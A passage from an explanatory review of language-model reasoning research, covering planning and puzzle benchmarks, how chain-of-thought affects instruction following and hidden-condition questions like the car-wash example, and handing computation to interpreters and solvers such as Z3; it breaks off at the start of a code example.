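Newer models can follow much longer plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains and have since added models from 2026. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues also ran three conventional planners, with 30 minutes for each task, and repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

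| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small, and the scores clearly contain some noise. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names but only 35 with ordinary ones. The progress since GPT-4.1, however, is far too large to be noise. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, more than the Tower of Hanoi needs with 10 disks. Planners still use much less computing power and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

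The random names lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's score much less than they lowered o1-preview's, possibly because Gemini recognizes the domains despite the new names. Its written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But it solved 7 fewer tasks in those four domains and 7 fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain the smaller drop. The model may still have recognized more domains than it mentioned. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that Gemini's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning.

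GPT-5.2 did even better on block stacking in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026). It solved all 48 problems, taking about 102 seconds on each, while a planner called Fast Downward solved 13 within five minutes. The problems were chosen to be difficult for planners, so this doesn't show that the model is better in general.

Other domains remain hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks about planning routes and jobs for rovers, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. Gemini also solved 15 of 45 tasks in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 34% of a different set of Sokoban puzzles, set in corridors of different lengths.

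Models improved at pencil-and-paper grid puzzles more recently. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests 51 models on 20 kinds of puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles, and o3 solved 3% in early 2025. Scores rose sharply from about November 2025.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives the most recent results, on very hard Sudoku, a Sudoku variant called Snowflake and large mazes. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 puzzles of each kind and solved none. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, in under a minute each. These puzzles came from a different version of the generator, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but an improvement from solving none to solving nearly all is hard to dismiss. The new models still had much more trouble with the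 hard Sudoku puzzles.

Some of the remaining failures have little to do with constraints. Each of the three models returned 16 to 18 grids of the wrong shape, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. These were presumably mazes, since a Sudoku row has only nine. A model could have found the right path and still been marked wrong for miscounting. Lawsen's complaint that puzzle tests confuse reasoning with typing therefore still applies to some results, though it doesn't explain the early errors in the Tower of Hanoi.

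### Puzzles and real tasks

These tests don't show how often real tasks have this structure. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning, and that few other problems allow a program to check every step. The puzzles also state all their conditions. In ZebraLogic, the clues come from a small set of sentence templates, so there is much less to misread than in an ordinary document. A model could do very well on these puzzles and still misunderstand a contract or a customer's request.

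Many real documents combine logical rules with matters of judgement, as the murder mysteries did. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a moderation policy under which a message is disruptive if it addresses a group that the policy protects and involves bias, violence or genocide.

Oh and colleagues measured how much worse models did when they handled the logic themselves instead of leaving it to a solver. In classifying messages, the gap was large for small models and much smaller for stronger ones. When asked to list the combinations of conditions that a policy allows, even GPT-5 missed more than 99% of those that the solver Z3 found. Length may again explain part of this gap, since 21 yes-or-no conditions have about 2 million combinations before the policy rules any out. A moderator judging one message doesn't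 need such a list, although someone testing the policy for loopholes might.

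## Tests where written reasoning breaks instructions or misses unstated conditions

Written reasoning helps much less with many everyday requests than with these puzzles, and sometimes it makes the answers worse. Some of these requests set rules for the form of the answer, such as a word limit, that take little working out. Others depend on a condition that the user doesn't mention because people take it for granted.

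### Instructions a program can check

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, mentioning AI three times or using no commas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran it with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. They also used ComplexBench, where instructions depend on one another and failing one can mean failing the next. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. These are some of the results, as the average share of instructions followed:

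| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, chain of thought | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

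With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell by 16 points, while the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 fell by less than one. Reasoning models also showed only small losses. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, two points below DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

Li, Yu and colleagues then read the outputs for more than 1,500 prompts. Written reasoning helped with some exact requirements, such as producing valid JSON (a format for structured data) or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but forgot a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that the user had ruled out, such as English text in a reply meant to be entirely in another language.

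One remedy is to have the model check its draft against the instructions. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score to 92.1%, slightly above direct answering, but it made most models worse on ComplexBench. Another is to train a separate classifier to decide when a chain of thought is worth writing. This brought Llama 3 8B back up from 59.0% to 69.7%, though it would have scored higher by never writing one.

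Training can have a similar effect to prompting. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models often got worse at this after reinforcement learning for reasoning or training to imitate long chains of thought, especially when they wrote at length. Simple fixes restored some of their ability to follow instructions but reduced reasoning performance somewhat. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself and found that reasoning models fail to follow those too.

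### Turning built-in thinking on and off

A chain-of-thought prompt adds reasoning steps but also changes the wording of the request. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off for the same prompt. Five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.6 to 3.5 points lower on IFEval with thinking on. Three of four versions of Tencent's Hunyuan scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher, and the fourth scored the same in both modes.

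These averages combine many gains and losses on individual prompts. Thinking fixed Qwen3-14B's responses to 4.8% of the prompts and spoiled its responses to 5.4%, for a net loss of 0.6 points. For Hunyuan-7B, the model with no net change, thinking changed the result on almost a quarter of the prompts.

Thinking raised Qwen3's compliance by 5.3 points on instructions that involve counting or coordination across the whole response, such as reaching a word count, using a letter a set number of times or starting a particular paragraph with a given word. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on instructions about exact form, which a single slip can break. These include using no commas, writing only in capitals, ending with a set phrase and repeating the prompt word for word.

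The split is partly circular for Qwen3, because Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing which types improved. Hunyuan is the better test, and the same groups moved in the same directions in all four of its models, with the counting group gaining 11 to 20 points and the exact-form group losing 5 to 10. Although *When Thinking Fails* lists wrapping the response in quotation marks among the things that reasoning helps with, Qwen3 consistently got worse at it.

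The pattern fits the theory fairly well. Written steps make it easier to keep a tally, because each count depends on the one before. Leaving out commas only requires the right choice at every token, with nothing to work out beforehand, so written reasoning helps little.

Longer responses explain much of the loss on instructions about exact form, since each extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only responses of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points. But this comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, which could be where the loss is largest.

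### Conditions that nobody states

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading models that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking. Over ten attempts, only 5 answered correctly every time.

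Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a benchmark of 500 questions around this kind of conflict. The main questions pair a tempting cue (a place is close, or an option is cheap or quick) with a hidden condition that rules that choice out. For example, a person can't carry a sofa home on foot, and a nearby shop is no use if it has closed. They asked each of 14 models every question ten times and counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%.

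The 75% ceiling is less bad than it sounds, because a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only about 74% of the questions if its errors were independent. The 500 questions also include many with no hidden condition. On the main questions, which all have one, the models' individual answers were right 84% of the time on average.

Some questions have no hidden condition. For example, someone who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash should walk. Under strict scoring, 12 of the 14 models did worse on these questions than on the originals, by as much as 38.5 points. Counting individual answers, 11 did worse. A model that answers "drive" to the original car wash question may therefore just favor the more cautious option, whatever the errand.

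The gift-card version changes much more than the hidden condition, however. For a later revision of the paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues made 100 new pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. They kept a pair only if at least four out of five people preferred one answer to the first version and the opposite answer to the second. These are some of the results, from July 2026:

| Model | Correct, condition applies | Correct, condition removed | Correct, object must be at the destination |
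|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 28% |

The last column covers the questions from the first column that resemble the one about the car wash. Some models now almost always get these right, possibly helped by the fame of the original question, but GPT-5.4 still failed about half of them. All ten models in the test did worse when the condition was absent than when it applied.

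### Knowledge that goes unused

A model that recommends walking can usually explain what a car wash does. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to a failure to activate knowledge that the models already have. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for that knowledge inside two open models, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

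Li, Krishnan and Padman first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at the end of a question, to detect whether the hidden condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of its signal only weakly predicted which answer the model preferred, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.22. They conclude that the models represent the condition but rarely use it in the decision.

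But a probe can succeed without detecting an unstated condition. A question about washing a car and one about a gift card differ in many words, so a classifier could tell them apart by those words alone.

The second experiment, activation patching, is stronger because it changes the activations and measures the effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave the model a version of the question that stated the condition and saved its activations at one layer. They then inserted those activations while the model processed a version that omitted the condition. In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the right answer rose by 6.4 nats (a unit of log-probability), which raised the odds from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. On questions where the condition didn't apply, the preference for the right answer fell by only 0.8 nats. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect.

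The title is somewhat stronger than these results support. The inserted activations came from a question that stated the condition, so the Qwen result shows that the model can use the condition once it is supplied, but doesn't prove that the model had already inferred it. The GPT-OSS result could mean that the model fails to use information it has, or that changing one layer was not enough, a possibility that Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge.

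The revised *The Model Says Walk* supports the more modest claim that models can apply the condition when someone points it out. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose 16 points more with an added sentence stating the condition than with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Models that already noticed the condition gained little.

### Whether more reasoning repairs the error

Li, Krishnan and Padman report that, across ten models, a chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by only 1 point when the hidden condition applied and lowered it by about 48 points when it didn't. Turning on Claude Opus 4.6's thinking mode cut its accuracy on questions without the condition from 60% to 4%, and larger thinking budgets didn't help. In their account, reasoning leads the model to mention the condition whether or not it applies, and then to give the cautious answer.

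The size of this effect is doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 always writes a chain of thought and has no budget setting, so its results in the thinking experiment should match those in the ordinary test. But its accuracy without the condition was 76% in the ordinary test and between 17% and 20% in the thinking experiment, so something other than the amount of reasoning must have changed. One of Claude's accuracies is also reported as −2%, which is impossible.

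The grading may have caused this collapse. A single language model, Qwen3-32B, judged all the answers. In the revised *The Model Says Walk*, a different judge was given a description of the hidden condition even for questions where the condition was absent, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. It made no such errors when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. This doesn't prove that the earlier experiment had the same fault, but such a fault would produce a similar collapse.

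When a program reads the answers to the new pairs, the harm and any benefit from a chain-of-thought prompt almost disappear. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested four models with three prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal down into steps or resources. They measured selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the cautious option when the condition applies than when it doesn't. The only clear improvement among the 12 combinations of prompt and model was a 4-point gain for DeepSeek-R1 when it was asked to break down the goal.

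The list of conditions had seemed to work much better on the original benchmark, where it raised Llama 4 Scout's overall strict score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But that gain came from questions with no hidden condition, and on questions with one, the prompt lowered Llama's score from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, but the same prompt made it less selective on the new pairs.

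Extra reasoning may fix the error for a particular model and prompt, but there is no good evidence that it does so generally. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the amount of built-in thinking on the new pairs, so its effect remains unknown.

### Three explanations

#### Attention drawn from the instruction

A long chain of thought may draw the model's attention away from what the user asked. Li, Yu and colleagues measured how much attention models gave to the words of each instruction while writing the final answer, and found that it dropped after a chain of thought. Some drop is expected because attention weights add up to one and the chain adds text to spread them over. The chain may also repeat the instruction, in which case the model can attend to the copy.

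Senthil Kumar's results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. He scored how closely the most relevant part of each chain matched the instruction. For counting and coordination, this score hardly predicted whether the model complied. For exact form, the chains before failed responses were slightly more relevant than those before successful ones.

He also tried patching on 156 cases where turning thinking on had made the model break an exact-form instruction. In 52% of them, at least one patch from the thinking-off run restored compliance, although the patches covered only the processing of the prompt. Some of the harm may therefore begin before the model writes any reasoning.

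#### A familiar pattern

The model may instead follow a pattern that is usually right, such as walking to places nearby. To test this, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the results with those for a coffee shop. In seven open models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The need to bring the car shifted the models towards driving, but distance, which should have had no effect, still had a strong one.

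This is the best evidence on the car wash error, but the test measured the models' preference before they wrote anything. It shows how direct answering goes wrong, and is not evidence that a chain of thought strengthens the pattern.

Word meanings can also interfere with tasks where they should be irrelevant. *Semantic Deception* (2025) replaced digits and arithmetic operators with new symbols and found that misleading associations made models worse at simple sums. It suggests that chains of thought may amplify the effect, though this is more a hypothesis than a measured result. However, o1-preview solved more of PlanBench's disguised block-stacking problems when they used misleading words than when they used random strings.

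#### Tasks that don't suit words

Some tasks may be hard to do in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six types of task from psychology on which thinking aloud or deliberating can make people do worse. Models were much less accurate with written reasoning on three of them: recognizing strings that follow a hidden grammar, recognizing faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. Results on the other three were mixed, so human difficulties are only a rough guide to where models will struggle.

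The largest loss was 36.3 percentage points, for o1-preview compared with GPT-4o. As with the grid puzzles, part of that gap may come from differences in training. A hidden grammar is hard to put into words, but that difficulty doesn't explain the other failures well, because a ban on commas and the fact that a car wash needs a car are both easy to state.

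## Experiments that hand the computation to an interpreter or solver

The model translates the problem into code or logic, an interpreter or solver runs the translation, and the model or a short script turns the result into an answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of finding when two trains will meet. The program calculates that they meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM, and the model converts this to 1:03 PM to choose one of the answer options.

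### The seating puzzle as a program

Here is the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cleo, written in Python for the solver Z3:

```python
from z3 import *

ana, ben, cleo = Ints("ana ben cleo")
s = Solver()
s.add(ana >= 1, ana <= 3, ben >= 1, ben <= 3, cleo >= 1, cleo <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ana, ben, cleo))
s.add(ana != 1)                      # clue 1
s.add(ben < cleo)                    # clue 2
s.add(Implies(ben == 1, ana == 3))   # clue 3

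print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

Each name stands for a seat number. The first `add` line limits the seats to 1, 2 and 3, and `Distinct` gives each person a different seat. The next three lines are the clues. The `check` command returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some arrangement meets every condition and "unsat" if none does. Here it returns "sat", and the last line prints the arrangement Z3 found, with Ana in seat 3, Ben in seat 1 and Cleo in seat 2.

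This doesn't show that there are no other solutions. To find out, we can forbid this one and solve again:

```python
s.add(Or(ana != 3, ben != 1, cleo != 2))
print(s.check())
```

The new condition requires at least one person to sit somewhere else. Z3 now returns "unsat", so the solution is unique.

A similar method tests whether a statement, such as "Ana is in seat 3", follows from the clues. We add the statement's opposite, `ana != 3`, to the original program. Z3 returns "unsat", which means the clues can't all be true unless Ana is in seat 3. With only clues 1 and 2, Z3 would return "sat" for both the statement and its opposite, so those two clues leave her seat undecided.

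A program can find every solution to a problem by forbidding each one it finds until none are left. In the moderation policy from Oh and colleagues, five conditions determine whether a message is disruptive, which gives 32 combinations of true and false. Z3 would find the seven combinations that make a message disruptive, then return "unsat".

### Programs for arithmetic

Two papers introduced this approach for word problems in November 2022, both mainly using Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write its steps as lines of Python. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The program sets `money_initial` to 23, multiplies 5 by 3 to get `money_spent`, and subtracts `money_spent` from `money_initial`. The value Python returns is used as the answer.

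Gao and colleagues tested PAL on GSM8K and on GSM-HARD, a version in which they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits:

| Method (all with Codex) | GSM8K | GSM-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The interpreter helped a little with the ordinary problems and far more with the large numbers. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues examined, the model wrote almost the same chain of thought for both versions of a problem, so it mostly had trouble with the arithmetic. PAL's score also fell by 11 points, which arithmetic can't explain, because Python handles seven digits as easily as one. The large numbers may have confused the model when it wrote the program, or made some of the problems absurd.

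When the model had to write the program and work out its output without an interpreter, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K, barely above direct answering. This fits the theory, because such a program contains the plan but none of the intermediate results.

On ordinary problems, a majority vote over repeated attempts can provide much of the benefit of an interpreter. With 40 attempts per problem, chain of thought scored 78.0% on GSM8K and PAL scored 80.4%. Voting reduced PAL's lead from 6.4 points to 2.4, probably because it removed many of the arithmetic errors.

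Chen and colleagues compared their programs with a simpler tool, a calculator that corrected the equations in a finished chain of thought. The calculator raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs raised it to 71.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's smaller gain to its rigid procedure, which missed many of the errors. A good program also seems to work as a kind of chain of thought, since writing it may get the model to set out the problem more carefully. When the model had to use names like `a` and `b` instead of meaningful ones, its score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, although the names don't affect how Python runs the program. When it had to write a single equation, it scored 45.8%.

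Programs helped most with financial questions, which often involve amounts in the millions. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables and text, Codex improved from 40.4% with a chain of thought to 64.5% with programs. GPT-4, a stronger model, still improved from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA and from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K.

### Formulas for logic

In 2023, several groups did the same for logic, but gave the tool different kinds of input. Logic-LM translates each problem into a formal language suited to the task, then calls a matching solver. LINC, from Olausson and colleagues, translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic for a theorem prover. It makes several translations and takes a majority vote, in case some are wrong. SatLM, from Ye and colleagues, has the model list the constraints, as in the seating program, and leaves the solver to work out the steps, which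 a PAL program has to give in order.

Logic-LM also tries to repair translations that don't run. Suppose the model misspells a name in clue 2 and writes `ben < clo`. Python stops with an error because `clo` is not defined. Logic-LM sends the error message and the faulty program back to the model, which writes a corrected version.

If the model writes `cleo < ben` instead, the program runs and produces no error message to send back. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) calls this kind of mistake semantic and the earlier kind syntactic. Error messages help only with syntactic mistakes. The uniqueness test would flag this program, because two orders satisfy the reversed clue and the other clues, but many mistranslations still leave a single solution.

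Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, list Logic-LM's results with GPT-4 alongside those of prompts without a solver:

| Questions | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school entrance exam) | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| FOLIO (logic problems by experts) | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% |
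| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| PrOntoQA (made-up categories) | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% |

Logic-LM gained 8 to 12 points over chain of thought on four of the five datasets but lost almost 16 on PrOntoQA. GPT-4 could already solve nearly all of the PrOntoQA problems with chain of thought, so the solver had little to add, and translating the problems introduced a new source of error. Logic-LM's scores include some answers that didn't come from a solver, because it falls back on chain of thought when it can't get a program to run.

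LINC reported a larger gain on ProofWriter with GPT-4, 26 points over chain of thought. Part of this gain may come from the voting rather than the theorem prover.

### The same benchmarks with newer models

The models in these experiments had little or no training in long written reasoning. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) tested whether solvers still help models that have had such training. They used 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from PrOntoQA and 300 from LogicalDeduction. The ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems had proofs of up to five steps.

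For chain of thought, the model received an instruction to reason step by step but no examples, and gave one answer. For the solver method, it received three examples and wrote its formulas once. A fixed program then converted them for Z3, a Python constraint library or the logic-programming system SWI-Prolog, depending on the benchmark. Neither method used repairs or voting, so any difference should come from the solver and the translation.

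| Model | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, chain of thought | LogicalDeduction, solver | Average change, all three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% | 98.66% | 100% | 99.67% | +0.63 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% | 98.66% | 99.67% | 98.67% | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87% | 98.61% | 100% | 99.33% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60% | 98.66% | 100% | 99.56% | −0.13 |

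All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with both methods. The average gain from the solver was below one percentage point for every model, and two did slightly worse with it. The largest gain on any one benchmark was Gemini's 2.23 points on ProofWriter.

The prompts slightly favored the solver version, since only that version included examples. When Wang, Seggoju and Paschke added examples to the chain-of-thought version too, GPT-5 reached 99.57% on ProofWriter, above its score with the solver. The other three models still scored a little lower than with the solver. The four models' solver scores on ProofWriter are almost identical, so the remaining errors probably come from something they share, such as the conversion program.

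In one of the few chain-of-thought failures, Claude misread a clue. The problem stated that a limousine was older than a sedan, but Claude wrote that the limousine was newer and concluded that a hatchback was the second-oldest of five vehicles. The clues make the limousine second-oldest, though the paper prints Claude's answer as the correct one, apparently by mistake. A solver wouldn't have helped if Claude had made the same error in the formulas.

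Results for smaller models varied far more:

| Model | Change with solver, LogicalDeduction | Change with solver, ProofWriter | Change with solver, PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +9.7 points | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | −8.3 | +8.3 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | −24.0 | −53.8 | −40.6 |

GPT-5-nano solved 98.8% of the ProofWriter problems in words but only 45.0% with the solver. It could evidently follow the arguments much better than it could write them as formulas. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 produced hardly any valid formulas, because they tried to solve the problems in words instead of translating them as instructed. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had similarly found that an early version of GPT-3 that was weak at coding did better with a chain of thought than with PAL.

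Wang, Seggoju and Paschke conclude that mid-sized open models can nearly match GPT-5 when they have a solver. This conclusion is fair for Qwen3-32B, which scored 95% to 98% with a solver. Gemma3-27B scored only 81% to 90%, though it scored higher on the problems for which it wrote valid formulas.

### Proofs of up to 17 steps

The benchmarks had become too easy to show differences between the methods, so Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated harder problems. Their program builds a proof of the required length in formal logic, and a language model then rewrites the facts and rules as a story in ordinary English. The task is to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.

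| Steps in the proof | Chain of thought | Solver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 points |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 |

Chain of thought and the solver version are almost equally accurate on proofs of up to five steps, the range that the benchmarks cover, but they diverge on longer ones. The solver version's accuracy falls from 96.0% on the shortest proofs to 73.7% at 14 to 17 steps, so it keeps about 77% of its initial accuracy, compared with about 62% for chain of thought. Judging from the scores, there are about 300 problems at each length, so the gap at the longest length is too large to be chance.

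Both methods are worse at deep proofs than these scores suggest. The correct answer to about 40% of the longest problems is "uncertain", and both methods got at least 94% of those right. When the correct answer was "true" or "false", chain of thought was right about 36% of the time and the solver version about 57%. Both probably tend to answer "uncertain" when they fail to find a proof. A solver will do this if the model leaves out a fact the proof needs or uses two names for the same property, because either error breaks the chain of rules.

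Wang, Seggoju and Paschke had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's wrong chain-of-thought answers to these problems. The models attributed 76% of the errors to faulty reasoning, which included misread premises, and 18% to invented facts. The remaining answers were empty, cut off or incoherent. Such answers made up 5 of the 40 errors sampled from the longest proofs, so some of the decline comes from GPT-5 failing to produce any usable reasoning.

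Irrelevant rules also reduced accuracy more for chain of thought than for the solver version. On proofs of six to nine steps, chain of thought fell from 83.0% with few irrelevant rules to 77.0% with many, while the solver version fell from 86.7% to 83.7%. Repeating facts and rules with different people's names had no clear effect on either.

When a formula was invalid, the system picked one of the options at random, which could have affected the size of the solver's lead. With three options, a third of these guesses are right, so the solver version gets some undeserved credit. But a practical system would retry or fall back on a chain of thought, as Logic-LM does. If a tenth of the formulas were invalid, guessing would add about 3 points to the score, while a fallback that is right 90% of the time would add 9. The score therefore probably understates how well a practical system would do.

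The problems also suit a solver. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke restricted the rules to definite clauses, which have a single conclusion, as in "if A and B, then C". The facts are less restricted and can include alternatives, such as that Mason "decorates minimally or uses fresh fruits", so a proof may have to rule one out. But the problems contain no statements like "every applicant has a guarantor who is not a relative of any other applicant", which are harder to translate. Each story also started out as formulas, so a faithful translation back into logic always exists. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke therefore regard the solver's lead as an upper bound.

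A filter on the problems probably had the opposite effect. A language model answered each new problem from the text alone, and the researchers discarded the problem if the model's answer differed from the solver's. This removed stories that didn't match their formulas, but it also removed problems that were too hard for that model. The model had therefore answered every remaining problem correctly without a solver, if only by luck. Chain of thought might well have scored lower if the problems hadn't been filtered.

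These biases make it hard to estimate the solver's advantage on other deep problems. The evidence that the advantage grows with depth is stronger, because the gap widens at every proof length beyond five steps and most of the design choices applied equally to short and long proofs.

### Prompted and trained tool use

Not every study in 2023 found that tools helped. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, argued that earlier papers had compared tools with weak alternatives. They ran 342 experiments on four models, with a calculator for arithmetic questions and Google Search for questions of fact. The versions without tools used either ordinary chain-of-thought prompts or the tool prompts with the tool switched off, in which case the model had to fill in the result itself.

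The tools brought no overall improvement. A prompt without tools gave the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tools were no more helpful with large numbers or obscure subjects, and they made the prompts 5 to 10 times as long. The models used the tools, but often badly. In a sample of errors on arithmetic questions, about 80% came from sending the calculator the wrong input.

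Jacovi and colleagues didn't test an interpreter or a solver, so their results don't contradict those for PAL and Program of Thoughts. Chen and colleagues also found that a calculator added little. In Jacovi and colleagues' study, a method with a calculator still scored highest on GSM8K for three of the four models. Their results are better evidence that a few examples in a prompt don't teach a model to use tools well than that the tools are useless.

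Since then, developers have begun to train models to use tools. ReTool (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to give the model practice in deciding when to call a tool and what to send it. This could reduce the wrong inputs that caused most of the arithmetic errors. GPT-5-nano's results suggest that a model that reasons well in words doesn't necessarily write formulas well, so models may need to practice writing them.

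The 2023 result may not hold for models trained in this way. Lin and Xu's experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests a real benefit, although the training itself may explain part of it. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, one with the tool and one without, and then compare them with the same token budget.

### Where a tool is worth using

Tools help most when the method is easy to state but long to carry out. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions in AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, by type and found that programs helped most with equations, repeated calculations, symbolic algebra and counting combinations. In one example, the model writes a cubic equation for an interest rate and passes it to SymPy, a Python algebra library. Programs did about as well as a chain of thought on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry.

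Gao and colleagues also found that chain of thought became less accurate on questions about rows of colored objects as the rows got longer, while PAL's accuracy stayed close to 100%. Solvers have the same advantage in long deductions and in searches through many combinations.

A solver can be worth using even when it doesn't raise accuracy, because it leaves formulas that a person or another program can check. Raza and Milic-Frayling built a system that does part of this checking automatically. For each condition, the model writes one example the condition should allow and one it should forbid, and Z3 tests both against the formula. For clue 2 of the seating puzzle, the model might give Ben in seat 1 and Cleo in seat 3 as the allowed example, and Ben in seat 3 and Cleo in seat 2 as the forbidden one. If the model had reversed the clue in its formula, both tests would fail.

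With GPT-4, this system answered 71.3% of the 230 law school entrance exam questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for Logic-LM. It marked about 50 answers as verified, and all of these were right once Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the dataset. A person would still have to check the other 180 or so, more than a third of which were wrong.

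## Errors that remain when a tool is used

A solver works out what follows from the formulas it receives, but it can't compare them with the original problem. Suppose a model translates clue 3 of the seating puzzle the wrong way round:

```python
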